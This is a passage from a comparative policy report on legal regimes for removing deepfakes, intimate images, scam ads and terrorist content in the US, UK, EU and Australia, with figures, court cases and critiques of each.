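A woman who finds a fake nude video of herself on a video-sharing site can send the site a written removal request, or authorise someone else to send it. The request must include a physical or electronic signature, enough information to find the video, contact details, and a short statement that she believes in good faith that the video is not consensual. The statement should include any information that would help the site check this. The Act does not say how a representative must prove they are authorised.

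The Act covers fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from a real image, so an obvious cartoon falls outside it. The person depicted must also be recognisable, from the face or from something like a birthmark. C.A. Goldberg's *Everything You Need to Know about the Take It Down Act*, a law firm's guide for victims, says that people whose faces are not visible may not be protected. The guide defines intimate images chiefly as those showing exposed genitals or female nipples, or realistic depictions of sexual acts. A fake that puts a stranger in a bikini probably doesn't qualify, although Masnick describes this as a widely promoted use of Grok, the chatbot on X.

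The duty applies to websites and apps that serve the public and primarily host what users post, and to any site that regularly publishes non-consensual intimate images. Email and broadband providers are exempt, as are sites that mostly publish their own material, even if they have a comment section. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) could not say whether a resale marketplace where sellers upload the listings "primarily" hosts user content, or whether a paid membership site serves the public. It advised any company with a reasonable chance of being covered to set up a removal process.

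### Copies and penalties

Within the same 48 hours, the platform must make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove known identical copies. According to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, the FTC uses stronger wording in its guidance, telling platforms that they "must find and remove" duplicates, and advises them to consider hashing, which turns an image into a digital fingerprint that software can look for in new uploads. The agency also recommends sharing the fingerprints with two nonprofits so that other platforms can block the same image.

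Neither the Act nor the guidance solves the problem of near-copies. If someone crops the video or uses an AI tool to generate a similar one, the victim may have to report the new file separately.

The maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC (2026). Nobody yet knows what counts as one violation. If each copy does, a platform that leaves up ten copies risks $530,880. Reed Smith pointed out that the total for a large platform could be staggering if the FTC counted each view of the image. A platform that made a reasonable attempt has a defence, because the Act penalises only a failure to "reasonably comply". The FTC also has to persuade a federal court to impose the penalty.

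A platform risks far less by removing too much than by removing too little. The Act protects it from any claim over a removal made in good faith, if the circumstances made unlawful publication apparent, even if the image turns out to be lawful. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, says this protection supports prompt action in close cases. A moderator who has 48 hours to decide on a doubtful request therefore has good reason to grant it.

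### Nothing for the person who posted

Section 3 does not require a platform to notify the person who posted an image that it has been removed. It has no counter-notice process, no duty to restore an image that turns out to be lawful, and no penalty for a false request. The requester must state a good-faith belief but does not have to swear to it.

Congress already had a model with all of these safeguards in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA), which gives platforms a safe harbour if they remove material after a copyright complaint. To be protected from the poster's claims as well, the platform has to tell the poster about the removal and accept a counter-notice. It then has to restore the material within 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant goes to court. Anyone who knowingly makes a false complaint can owe damages. People still abuse the system, but posters can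 contest a removal.

Under Section 3, a stalker could get an adult performer's lawful videos removed by signing a request in the performer's name. The performer may notice only when their income falls. The platform may offer an appeal but does not have to, and it is not liable if it acted in good faith. To sue the stalker, the performer would need to know who sent the request.

The FTC's guidance widens this gap by recommending that platforms give each request an identifying number, let the requester track it, and tell that person whether the image came down and, if not, why. These steps are sensible for victims, and the same software could also notify the poster, as long as the message didn't identify who complained, because naming the victim to an abusive former partner could be dangerous.

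### A duty wider than the crime

*A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), published on Eric Goldman's blog, warned that the removal duty may reach more content than the criminal ban. The statute's text supports this. To convict someone of publishing an intimate image of an adult, prosecutors must show, among other things, that the person did not voluntarily expose what the image shows in a public or commercial setting, that the image is not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher intended or caused harm. The criminal section also exempts good-faith disclosures for purposes such as medical education or reporting a crime. The removal duty in Section 3 depends only on whether the image is intimate and whether the person in it consented to its publication.

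If a mayor undresses at a street festival and a local reporter posts the video, the reporter has probably committed no crime, because the mayor chose to undress in public. But the video shows the mayor naked and was published without the mayor's consent, so the mayor can file a removal request that looks valid. The platform could refuse, arguing that Congress meant "nonconsensual" to have the same limits throughout the Act, but it would have to test that argument at its own expense to keep one reporter's video online.

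Most requests will be very different from this. The missing exceptions would almost never apply to a realistic fake of a private person having sex, so their absence hardly matters in such cases.

### The First Amendment argument

Civil liberties groups mostly accept the Act's purpose but object to its procedure. Techopedia's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Gives Platforms 48 Hours to Remove Deepfakes* (2026) quoted two of them. Public Knowledge called the problem "real and urgent" but said the removal system lacked essential safeguards against abuse and censorship. The Electronic Frontier Foundation predicted that people would use the system to remove lawful speech because it has broad definitions and few safeguards. Their constitutional objection is that Congress has used the threat of a fine to get speech removed before any court has found it unlawful, with less procedure than courts usually expect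 when the government suppresses speech.

Supporters can reply that no official chooses the target, that the Act covers a kind of image with little value to public debate, and that platforms did a poor job when removal was voluntary. Techopedia described a 2024 audit that supports the last point. Researchers posted 50 AI-generated nude images of invented people on X, then reported 25 as copyright violations and 25 under X's own policy against non-consensual nudity. X removed all the images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but had removed none of the others after three weeks.

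The sample is small, and X may respond differently to a real victim who writes repeatedly. But the difference is too large to be due to chance, and it is strong evidence that a legal duty gets images removed when a platform's own rules do not. The result also weakens the case for leaving out the poster's rights. Copyright law provides for notice and counter-notice, but those steps come after removal, so the copyright complaints still succeeded in about a day.

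Few members of Congress seemed troubled by the omission. The House passed the Act by 409 votes to 2.

### Fear of selective enforcement

A second objection is that the FTC may not be able to enforce the law fairly. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, raised this doubt in CyberScoop's *Here's how the FTC plans to enforce the Take It Down Act*. She said the agency had no experience of regulating content moderation and would need staff and technology on the scale of a major platform's. With fewer resources, the FTC will have to choose which cases to pursue.

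Critics fear that politics will guide the FTC's enforcement. In March 2025, before the Act passed, President Trump told Congress that he planned to use it himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online. Techdirt, a harsh critic of the FTC, reported that in June 2026 the agency sued a transgender health nonprofit, a month after a federal court held that its investigation of the group violated the First Amendment. The case did not involve intimate images, but Section 3 of the Act extends the FTC's reach to nonprofits, which are usually outside its jurisdiction, so the agency could also take action against a volunteer-run forum or an online archive.

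The Act's uncertain scope makes selective enforcement easier, since many companies can't be sure they comply. The FTC can also demand documents at any time, as Reed Smith noted, and an investigation is expensive even for a company that wins. But the Act doesn't let the agency fine a platform for hosting criticism of the president. The FTC can fine a platform only if it misses the deadline after a valid request to remove an intimate image, or if it has no proper removal process. These grounds are much narrower than those available to Indian officials. Branum also said that some of the FTC's demands, such as simple reporting forms, matched what civil society groups had recommended.

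Fears of misuse do not appear to have led to a lawsuit over Section 3 yet. The alerts that WilmerHale and Inside Privacy published when enforcement began mention none. Platforms gain little by challenging a law that protects them when they remove too much, and a poster who never learns of a request is badly placed to challenge it. Companies do sue when a law threatens their products. Masnick reported that xAI, which makes Grok, went to court in July 2026 to block a Minnesota law against "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Masnick, who dislikes both the company and the tools, thought it had a good case because the state had drafted the law too broadly.

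### The first six months

A week before the deadline, the FTC's chairman wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, Reddit, Snapchat, TikTok and X, to remind them of their duties. On the day of the deadline, the agency opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid removal requests or provide no way to submit them (FTC, 2026).

The FTC also sent warnings to 12 nudification sites (JURIST, *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply*, 2026). The template letter raised the lack of a removal process and urged immediate compliance, but added that it was not a formal determination that the sites had broken the law.

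The FTC does not appear to have brought a case under Section 3 by early December 2026, or published the number of complaints it has received. It was still inviting complaints in late September, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). Six months is a short time for a federal agency to investigate a company and take it to court, so the absence of a case is weak evidence about whether platforms are complying.

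Outsiders cannot check for themselves either. Reed Smith pointed out that the Act does not require platforms to report how many requests they receive, refuse or later find to be false. Platforms that follow the FTC's advice on tracking numbers will already have most of these figures in a database. Unless the figures are published, neither the groups that predicted mass abuse nor the officials who promised relief for victims can show that they were right.

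### The two sites that a warrant closed

A notice form does little against a site that exists to publish fake nudes. On 12 June 2026 the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security announced that they had seized two such sites, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com. The sites carried thousands of fake sexual images of famous women, including athletes, journalists and royalty, and visitors could browse by tags such as "rape" and "degradation". The National Law Review's *Deepfake Site Taken Down by DOJ + DHS* (2026) reports that Italian police had alerted the Americans, who shared their evidence with France, and that French police arrested someone in Nice two days before the announcement.

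WilmerHale reported that the government used a federal warrant, relying on the Act's criminal provisions. A judge must find probable cause based on sworn evidence before issuing one. The owner of a seized site normally gets no hearing beforehand, but learns who seized it and can contest the seizure in court.

A warrant was appropriate for these seizures. Seizing a domain removes everything on the site at once, lawful or not, so it needs independent review more than removing a single post does, and a site with these tags is not hard to judge. Requiring a warrant for every fake nude on a large platform would be far too slow. But the seizures show that the government can close an entire site without an official acting alone, unlike when Taiwan's interior ministry blocked Xiaohongshu.

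### Fraud and elections

The advertisement with the cloned finance minister would be easier to keep online in the United States than in any of the three Asian countries. The FTC's impersonation rule, in force since April 2024, bans posing as a government body, an official or a business. The agency can sue the swindler for penalties and refunds to victims. But the rule does not require platforms to remove anything, and neither the minister nor a victim can force removal within 48 hours. A 1996 law known as Section 230 protects platforms from most claims over what others post. Unlike India's safe harbour, this protection generally does not depend on removing unlawful material.

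On 24 September 2026 the FTC (2026) asked for public comment on updating the rule, or taking other action, to address platforms' part in these scams. It is concerned with ad optimisation, in which software shows an advertisement to the people most likely to respond. MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026) quoted the agency's criticism that platforms profit from this "regardless of whether the third parties are legitimate". The FTC has not yet proposed wording. A rule about how platforms select and promote advertisements would resemble Singapore's directives on scam screening more than a takedown power, and it would not cover the comedian's unpaid clip.

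In 2024 California went beyond intimate deepfakes and passed two laws on deceptive fakes of election candidates. One required large platforms to remove or label the fakes, and removals were due within 72 hours of a report. The other let people sue those who distributed them. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign advertisement with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, challenged both laws, as did X and the satirical site The Babylon Bee. In August 2025 a federal judge, John Mendez, struck both down. He held that Section 230 overrode the platform law. He also held that the other law violated the First Amendment, because it restricted political speech by its content when the state had less restrictive ways to respond, including speech of its own. The rulings do not settle whether the TAKE IT DOWN Act is valid, since Congress can exempt that law from Section 230 and it covers material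 far from political debate. They suggest, however, that an American law allowing the minister to remove the nap-tax clip would soon be struck down.

### Britain's version

The United Kingdom has adopted the same 48-hour limit, though the details differ. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, adds the duty to the country's main online safety law, the Online Safety Act 2023. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) explains how the duty works, and Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) describes the related powers.

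| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Images covered | Intimate images that someone published without consent | Intimate images that it is a crime to share |
| Copies | Known identical copies | The same or substantially the same content |
| When a platform may refuse | The request is not valid; no other ground in the Act | The platform considers that the image falls outside the definition, or that the person reporting it is neither the subject nor acting for them |
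| Search engines | Probably outside the Act | Covered |
| Maximum fine | $53,088 per violation | 10% of worldwide revenue |

Two of these differences help the poster. The British duty follows the criminal offence, which exempts most images of people who undress voluntarily in public, so a platform could cite that exemption to refuse the mayor's request. The law also states the grounds for refusal, so a moderator who doubts a report can rely on them. The government can change what a report must contain if people misuse the system, and its memorandum mentions fairness to other users. The Online Safety Act already requires platforms to accept complaints from users whose posts they remove as illegal.

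The UK's wider rule on copies should catch the cropped versions that the American law misses, but it may also catch a news report that shows a blurred version of the image. Ministers can also authorise "trusted flaggers" to make reports and set up a register of images that platforms would have to keep off their services. The UK government says it wants victims to have to report an image only once, but platforms would have to block any image added to the register by mistake too.

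Ofcom, which enforces the online safety law, said in September that it would consult by the end of the year on how its codes of practice should reflect the 48-hour rule. Ferguson (2026), in *Ofcom consults on forcing tech firms to remove non-consensual intimate images*, reported on 25 November that the consultation had begun. The duty itself may not bind platforms yet, because parts of the new Act start on different dates. Platforms do have a related obligation now, because Ofcom (2026) gave them until 30 September to use hash matching against intimate images, including explicit deepfakes, or to prove that they had something equally effective.

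## European Union: fast removal with a built-in complaint system

The European Union gives users most of the rights that the American 48-hour rule leaves out. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires a platform that removes a post to tell the author why and accept a complaint. An author who is still dissatisfied can take the case to an outside dispute body. The Act has applied to platforms across the EU since February 2024, though the smallest companies are exempt from the complaint rules. It covers both AI-generated and ordinary content.

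The Act leaves the definition of illegal content to national laws and other EU laws. The cloned finance minister's advertisement, for example, is illegal because fraud is a crime in every member state. The Act requires platforms to handle reports in a "timely" manner but sets no fixed number of hours for removal. Fines for breaking the Act can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

### Orders from national authorities

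Article 9 covers takedown orders but does not give any official the power to issue one, so an official who wants the advertisement removed has to rely on another law. Italy's financial regulator, Consob, for example, can order internet providers to block websites that sell investments without a licence. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states, by June 2027, to let authorities order the removal of fake intimate images. The safe harbour doesn't protect a platform from such orders, according to a recital in *Chapter II*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's annotated copy of the Act.

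Article 9 requires an order to state its legal basis, why the content is illegal, exactly where the content is and how to challenge the order. The platform must pass the reasons and the options for challenge to the person who posted the content, normally no later than when it removes the content. That person has no such right against a police direction in Singapore or an official notice in India.

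National authorities sent Facebook 1,965 orders against content in the first half of 2025, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Of these, 407 concerned fraud, 176 impersonation and nine intimate images of adults. Germany sent 744, and seven member states sent none. Indian officials flagged far more, about 298,000 web addresses in five months of 2026. One order can list many items, but that probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

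Facebook took a median of 16.2 hours to carry out an order. It first checks the content against its own rules and removes anything that breaks them. If the content doesn't break its rules, Facebook checks whether the order is valid and may then hide the content only in the country where it is illegal. In India, Meta reportedly skips these checks.

A comedian whose clip is removed under an Article 9 order has to challenge the authority under national law, because the Act's complaint system covers only the platform's own decisions. The quality of the national remedy therefore varies by country.

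### Notices and trusted flaggers

Anyone can report illegal content under Article 16. The notice must explain why the content is illegal and give its exact address, and the sender must normally provide a name and declare good faith. A platform that ignores a notice can lose its safe harbour, but only if a diligent company could have recognised the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A moderator can easily see that the trading advertisement is a fraud, but it might take a lawyer to decide whether the comedian's nap-tax clip breaks the law, so the platform can probably leave the clip up without losing protection.

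Users sent Facebook about 654,000 notices in the first half of 2025. About 121,000 led to removal under Facebook's own rules, and about 5,200 led to a restriction on legal grounds. Meta reports that staff reviewed the notices, applying the original decision to duplicates, and that the median time to act was 9.2 hours.

Article 22 gives quicker review to notices from trusted flaggers, organisations that a national regulator has recognised for their expertise in detecting illegal content. They must be independent of the platforms and publish a yearly report, and the regulator can withdraw their status if they send inaccurate notices. Trusted flaggers can't compel a platform to remove content.

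Facebook attributed 401 notices to trusted flaggers in the same period, 254 of them about fraud. It removed content after 220 of the fraud notices, a far higher success rate than ordinary users had. Trusted flaggers' priority saved little time, however, as the median time was 8.4 hours. These figures exclude 339 notices that Meta could not assign to either Facebook or Instagram. None of those led to a removal, so the true success rate may be lower.

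### One wrongly removed clip

Suppose someone in the minister's office reports the nap-tax clip as illegal, and a Facebook moderator removes it by mistake. The comedian can then take these steps.

| Step | Limit in the Act | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| The platform acts on the notice | "Timely" | Median 9.2 hours (Facebook) |
| The platform sends a statement of reasons | By the time the restriction starts | No published figure |
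| The platform decides the comedian's complaint | "Timely"; the comedian has at least six months to complain | Median 0.9 hours (Facebook and Instagram) |
| A dispute body rules | 90 days, or 180 in complex cases | Average 65 days (Appeals Centre Europe) |
| The platform decides whether to follow the ruling | None | Median 42.5 hours (Facebook) |

Under Article 17, the statement of reasons must name the law or platform rule that the clip supposedly broke and disclose whether the platform acted on a notice and whether it used automated tools. The platform reveals who sent the notice only if that is strictly necessary, so the comedian would learn that somebody had complained but probably not that the complaint came from the minister's office.

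The complaint to the platform is free, and Article 20 does not allow software alone to decide it. The median decision time of 0.9 hours is fast, though it suggests that most complaints get only a brief look. If this complaint succeeds, the clip could be back online the same day.

If it fails, the comedian can choose any dispute body that a national regulator has certified under Article 21. One of the busiest is Appeals Centre Europe, which covers six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. It does not accept disputes about impersonation or illegal content, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026), so it could help only if Facebook had removed the clip under another of its own rules, such as the one on misinformation.

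Rulings are not binding, but platforms must engage with the process in good faith. Facebook received 491 decisions from dispute bodies in the first half of 2025. The bodies reversed Facebook's moderation decisions in 295 of them, and Facebook reported implementing 32%. In December 2025, a Czech photographer disputed the removal of an artistic nude, and Meta restored it in March 2026.

The comedian can also go to court at any stage. In practice the first complaint matters most, because a favourable ruling from a dispute body would come about ten weeks later and the platform could ignore it.

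### How often platforms reverse themselves

Users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems in the Act's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). None of the Asian governments covered so far publishes a comparable figure for its takedown orders.

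People are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case, so the 30% is not an error rate for all removals. Facebook removed 23.8 million ordinary posts and comments in the EU in the first half of 2025. It received 2.25 million complaints about removals, some of which concerned earlier removals, and restored 786,000 items. That is 35% of the items complained about and about 3% of the number removed. Other wrongly removed items must have stayed down because the people who posted them never complained.

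The success rate of complaints differs widely by subject. When users complained about the removal of their ordinary posts, Facebook restored 54% of those removed as fraud but only 12% of those removed as hateful conduct. For advertisements and other commercial content that Meta removed as fraud on Facebook and Instagram, the share was 16%. Meta may make fewer mistakes with advertisements, or it may examine advertisers' complaints more sceptically. The first explanation would support Taiwan's choice to limit its 24-hour rule to paid advertising.

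Almost all of these figures concern the platforms' own rules. According to the European Commission, platforms based 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 on their terms and conditions rather than on reports of illegal content. Facebook's closest category to legal removals covers intellectual property, defamation, privacy and other illegal content. Authors filed 10,141 complaints in that category, and Facebook restored 4,133 items, or 41%. The category does not show which removals officials ordered, and none of the figures separates synthetic from ordinary content.

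Results from dispute bodies also need careful interpretation. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026 and made 10,285 decisions. In 72% of these, the platform did not supply the content, so the centre ruled for the user by default without judging the post. It overturned the platform's decision in 59% of the 2,907 cases it could review. Among nearly 600 cases about removed posts, the share was 52%.

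Platforms gave the centre even less material on suspended accounts. More than 5,000 eligible users asked it to review a suspension, but it received enough information for fewer than 150 decisions.

### One hour for terrorist content

The EU's only administrative takedown power with a fixed deadline covers terrorist content. Under a regulation adopted in 2021, an authority in any member state can order a platform to remove such content throughout the EU within one hour. A platform that persistently fails to comply can face a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

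A removal order must include reasons and explain how to challenge it. Journalistic, artistic, educational and research material is exempt. If the platform has never received an order before, the authority must normally explain the procedure at least 12 hours in advance. If the order comes from abroad, the platform's home authority receives a copy and can review it within 72 hours, according to *Evaluatie Uitvoeringswet verordening terroristische online inhoud*, an official Dutch evaluation. The platform or the author has 48 hours to request this review. Either can also sue in the country that issued the order, but the content stays down in the meantime.

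Member states issued more than 3,400 orders between July 2023 and October 2026, according to *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (The Brussels Times, 2026), which reports on a Commission evaluation. The pace seems to be rising. The Commission knew of 349 orders by the end of 2023, according to EU Monitor, a site that publishes EU documents. The Dutch authority issued about 330 orders in 2024 and 2025 and estimated that this was about a fifth of the EU total, which implies around 1,650 orders across the EU in those two years. If the counts are consistent, about 1,400 followed in the first ten months of 2026.

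Almost nobody has challenged an order. The EU Fundamental Rights Agency's study of the regulation, *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), drew on interviews with 62 officials, platform staff and outside experts. It found no court challenge to an order in any member state by the end of 2024, and no case in which a home authority had cancelled a foreign order. The English summary of the Dutch evaluation, WODC's *Evaluation of Implementation Act on the Regulation on Terrorist Content Online* (2026), reports no objection or appeal in the Netherlands by June 2026.

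Officials told FRA that there is little to appeal because they order the removal only of clearly terrorist material. Dutch evidence partly supports this. The Dutch authority is independent of the police, and about three-quarters of the content it flags never leads to an order because it is borderline or already gone. The evaluation found no sign that the authority systematically removes lawful content, but noted that no judge has tested the authority's decisions.

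But authors often don't know they can appeal. FRA found that some platforms told them nothing useful, and authorities can delay the notice for reasons of public security. The home authority's review can also be superficial. One official responsible for it said, "I don't always open the file to see the content", and explained that European states trust one another. Since about 84% of the orders sent through Europol's system by March 2025 targeted jihadist material, mistakes are likely to affect mainly Muslims and Arabic speakers.

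The EU's one-hour deadline is open to doubt. In 2020 France's Constitutional Council struck down a national law that gave platforms one hour to remove terrorist and child abuse material after an official notification, partly because it infringed free expression. Some officials told FRA that they would accept removal within 24 hours, and some delay orders so they can send several together. The one-hour deadline makes most sense for attack footage that is still spreading.

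### Official pressure without an order

Police more often send a referral, which is an informal request for a platform to check whether content breaks the platform's rules. Because referrals are informal, the regulation's safeguards don't apply to them. Authorities sent almost 190,000 referrals over the same period as the 3,400 orders.

Referrals work partly because an order may follow. Officials described this to FRA as an advantage, since a platform that expects an order usually removes the content first. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online* (2026) reports that Germany's federal police issued 245 orders in 2025, down from 482 in 2024, because platforms were already removing more content after a request. The drop in orders means that fewer removals came with formal reasons and a route to court.

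Critics of the Digital Services Act worry that trusted flaggers will bring the same pressure to other subjects. The Act requires trusted flaggers to be independent of platforms but not of governments, and a recital names police referral units as possible candidates. WODC suggests that the Dutch government consider making its terrorist content authority a trusted flagger so that it can act on "borderline" material, which is extremist content that worries officials but does not meet the legal definition of terrorist content. This would let a state body ask for priority review of posts that it has no power to order removed.

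The worry is reasonable, but the evidence so far suggests that referrals are the larger problem. Facebook handled a few hundred notices from trusted flaggers in six months, mostly about fraud, and it can reject them. Governments could reduce the risk by keeping police out of the trusted flagger scheme. Requiring platforms to tell the author when a notice came from a public authority would also help, since officials don't need the anonymity that protects victims.

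### Scam advertisements that stay up

Fraud victims, by contrast, object that the system leaves too much online. If a platform rejects a scam report, the person who made it can also use the Article 20 complaint system. In the first half of 2025, Facebook received 306,193 complaints from people who had reported advertising and other business content, and it removed content after 803 of them, about one in 380.

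Many of those people may have reported advertisements that were merely annoying. But Appeals Centre Europe reviewed 45 cases of suspected scam content that platforms had left up and decided that 36 should have come down. The sample is small, and people who go to a dispute body probably have stronger cases than most, but the result still suggests that platforms reject many valid reports.

Even then, a ruling may not help quickly. In March 2026 a media charity asked the centre to review a TikTok video in which someone had used AI to change a newsreader's words about Russian missile attacks on Ukraine. The centre ruled that the video broke TikTok's policy, but it was still online in mid-April.

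Defenders of the Act can point out that Facebook's median of 9.2 hours is well under the American limit of 48 hours, and that a platform without a fixed deadline can take longer over a doubtful clip. But a median doesn't show how long the slowest cases take, and a fraudulent advertisement can cheat many people in a day. A fixed limit for obvious fraud in paid advertisements would help victims without rushing decisions about satire.

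Enforcement has focused on platforms' systems rather than individual advertisements. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made Meta's commitments to simplify its reporting and complaint tools binding. Users will reach the form for reporting illegal content within two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Meta has four months to comply, which puts the deadline nearly three years after the Commission opened the case in April 2024.

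On impersonation, the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly because anyone could buy the blue tick that users took as a sign of a verified account. It argued that this exposed people to scams. In September 2025 it also asked Apple, Google, Microsoft and Booking.com how they deal with financial scams, though these requests are not findings that the companies broke the law.

Financial liability may influence platforms more than these procedures do. In November 2025 EU negotiators agreed on payment rules under which platforms can be liable to banks that have reimbursed fraud victims, if the platforms knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. Advertisers of financial services would also have to show the largest platforms that they are authorised to sell those services. Like Taiwan's law, the agreement ties a platform's liability to victims' losses.

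### Russmedia: checks before publication

In one case, even fast removal came too late. On 1 August 2018, someone posted an advertisement on publi24.ro, a Romanian marketplace run by Russmedia, that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and phone number (SCL, *ECJ rules online marketplaces are responsible for personal data in user ads*, 2025). Russmedia removed it less than an hour after she complained, but other websites had already copied it. The photographs were real, not AI-generated, but someone could now make the same kind of advertisement with synthetic ones.

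The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on 2 December 2025 that the marketplace was responsible for the personal data in the advertisement. According to the court's *Data protection* (2025), a marketplace must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data before publishing them. It must then check that the advertiser is the person shown or has that person's explicit consent, and refuse the advertisement otherwise. It must also take security measures against copying.

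The marketplace cannot use the hosting safe harbour as a defence against these duties. The law firm note *CJEU Rules on Online Marketplaces Liability for User Content Under the GDPR* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2025) describes this as a departure from long-standing case law. The court was interpreting EU data protection law and the older safe harbour that applied in 2018. The Digital Services Act kept much the same protection for hosts and leaves data protection law intact, so the ruling probably matters under that Act too.

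The ruling is limited to sensitive data, which includes information about a person's health, sex life, religion or political opinions. A fake advertisement for a woman's sexual services clearly qualifies, but an advertisement like the one with the cloned finance minister usually would not. The ruling also concerned a marketplace for advertisements, so it does not settle whether a social network has to check ordinary posts before they appear.

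Bird & Bird's *CJEU’s Russmedia decision*, another law firm's analysis, questions whether smaller companies, or platforms with very large numbers of advertisements, can do such checks. Software would have to do much of the checking, and it would sometimes reject lawful advertisements, such as one for a sexual health clinic or a support group for gay teenagers. The cautious choice for a small marketplace would be to reject anything that mentions these subjects. A check before publication would have protected the woman in the Russmedia case much better than any takedown deadline, but wrongful rejections are harder to detect than mistaken takedowns because an advertisement that never appears leaves no public trace.

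## Australia and South Korea: removal by a specialised regulator

An Australian who finds a fake nude image of herself online can ask a public official, the eSafety Commissioner, to order its removal within 24 hours. In South Korea, a committee does a similar job and starts by asking the platform to remove the content. Both bodies do this work full time, unlike the police forces and ministries that send notices in India, and both handle synthetic and ordinary content.

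### What the Commissioner can order

Australia's *Online Safety Act 2021* has separate schemes for the bullying of children, the abuse of adults and intimate images shared without consent. The eSafety Commissioner's office (eSafety) can send a removal notice to a platform or hosting company. The recipient has 24 hours to comply, down from 48 under the previous law, according to eSafety's *Online Safety Act 2021 Fact sheet*. The maximum penalty for a company was A$555,000 when the Act began and has risen since. Platforms usually comply by hiding the content from users in Australia.

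The test for intimate images is whether the image shows, or appears to show, a person's private parts or private activity, and whether that person consented to its publication. Altered images count, including deepfakes, and nobody has to prove that the poster meant harm. The Act exempts images that an ordinary reasonable person would find acceptable to share. That exemption would probably protect the reporter who filmed a mayor undressing at a street festival, unlike the American 48-hour rule.

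The test for abuse of adults is much stricter. An ordinary reasonable person must conclude that the poster probably intended to cause serious harm to a particular Australian adult, and an ordinary reasonable person in the target's position must find the material menacing, harassing or offensive. Serious harm includes serious distress, but not ordinary grief, fear or anger. Anyone seeking a removal notice under this scheme must first complain to the platform.

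The comedian's nap-tax clip would almost certainly stay up under this test, since embarrassing a minister isn't serious harm. The fraudulent advertisement with the minister's cloned face would probably fall outside the test too, because the swindler wants the viewers' money and isn't particularly trying to distress the minister.

eSafety received 13,585 valid complaints about the abuse of adults from 2021–22 to December 2025, according to its *LOG 183 Document Set* (2026). It found that only 640 of them, about one in 21, met the legal threshold, and it issued 22 formal removal notices.

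### A penalty for deepfakes

In 2025 the Federal Court ordered Anthony Rotondo to pay A$343,500 for posting deepfakes of well-known Australian women on the now-closed website MrDeepFakes (eSafety's *Court orders $343,500 penalty for posting deepfakes of Australian women*). Information Age's *Australian man fined $350k for making AI deepfakes* reported that he had posted 12 pornographic fakes of six women between late 2022 and October 2023. The penalty was the first of its kind in Australia.

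Rotondo at first refused to comply with removal notices, according to *Prof McGlynn's Expert Testimony Key to Landmark Deepfake Abuse Case in Australia*. McGlynn, an expert witness in the case, wrote that the judge relied on her evidence that deepfakes harm victims as much as real images do. eSafety began the case in October 2023, and the penalty came almost two years later. A removal notice is much faster, but it works only if the recipient obeys it or someone else can take the image down.

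eSafety said it had removed more than 85% of the image-based abuse material reported in the previous financial year. That is a high rate, though the figure doesn't separate deepfakes from real images or formal notices from informal requests.

The Commissioner can have a particular image of an adult removed but has less power over the services that make such images. The industry codes on unlawful material cover only child sexual exploitation, according to eSafety's *LOG 187 Document Set* (2026), so eSafety can't use them against the systematic abuse of adults. In September 2025 it formally warned a British company behind two "nudify" websites that attracted about 100,000 Australian visitors a month. It could issue the warning because people had used the sites to make sexual images of schoolchildren.

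### The post about Teddy Cook

Two cases about posts on X have tested how people can challenge the Commissioner. Neither post was synthetic, but a deepfake would fall under the same Act and the same tribunal.

In February 2024 Christopher Elston, a Canadian activist, shared a Daily Mail article about Teddy Cook, a transgender man on a World Health Organization advisory panel. Elston called Cook a woman and suggested that the panel's members belonged in psychiatric wards. Cook complained to eSafety, which first sent X an informal request. X replied that the post did not break its rules. On 22 March, about three weeks after the complaint, eSafety issued a formal notice and X hid the post in Australia. The 24-hour limit started only with the formal notice, by which time the post had more than 377,000 views.

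Elston and X both went to the Administrative Review Tribunal, an independent body that reconsiders government decisions. The tribunal decides each case afresh on all the evidence, whereas Singapore's tribunal can cancel a police direction only on narrow grounds. The original Australian bill did not provide for eSafety to review its own decisions. Parliament made a late change to add an internal review after critics complained that posters had no chance to be heard.

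The official who issued the notice seems to have had little more than the post, the article and Cook's complaint. eSafety argued that the tribunal should also be limited to what an ordinary reader of X could see. The Administrative Review Tribunal's *Decision and Reasons for Decision* (2025) rejected that argument. The tribunal said that officials may act on first impressions in urgent cases, but that a review should consider everything that has come to light since, including the poster's own account. It also held that harm must more likely than not have been intended, whereas eSafety had argued that a "real chance" was enough.

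The tribunal set the notice aside on 1 July 2025. It found the post offensive and accepted that someone who saw only the post might think Elston had meant to cause serious harm. But Elston had not heard of Cook before reading the article, and he had tagged the WHO in the post, not Cook. The tribunal had no doubt that he was indifferent to Cook's distress, but it did not consider this the same as intending serious harm.

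By then the post had been hidden in Australia for 15 months. A quick decision on limited evidence can be reasonable for a threat or an intimate image, but this post was part of a political argument, and the missing context changed the result. The notice also may not have helped Cook much. Elston posted about him 31 more times, and his posts about Cook reached about 6.7 million views.

eSafety told OUTinPerth that this was the first time the tribunal had reviewed a decision in which eSafety had found that a post met the legal test. A single case in more than three years can't show how often such decisions are wrong.

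### An informal alert

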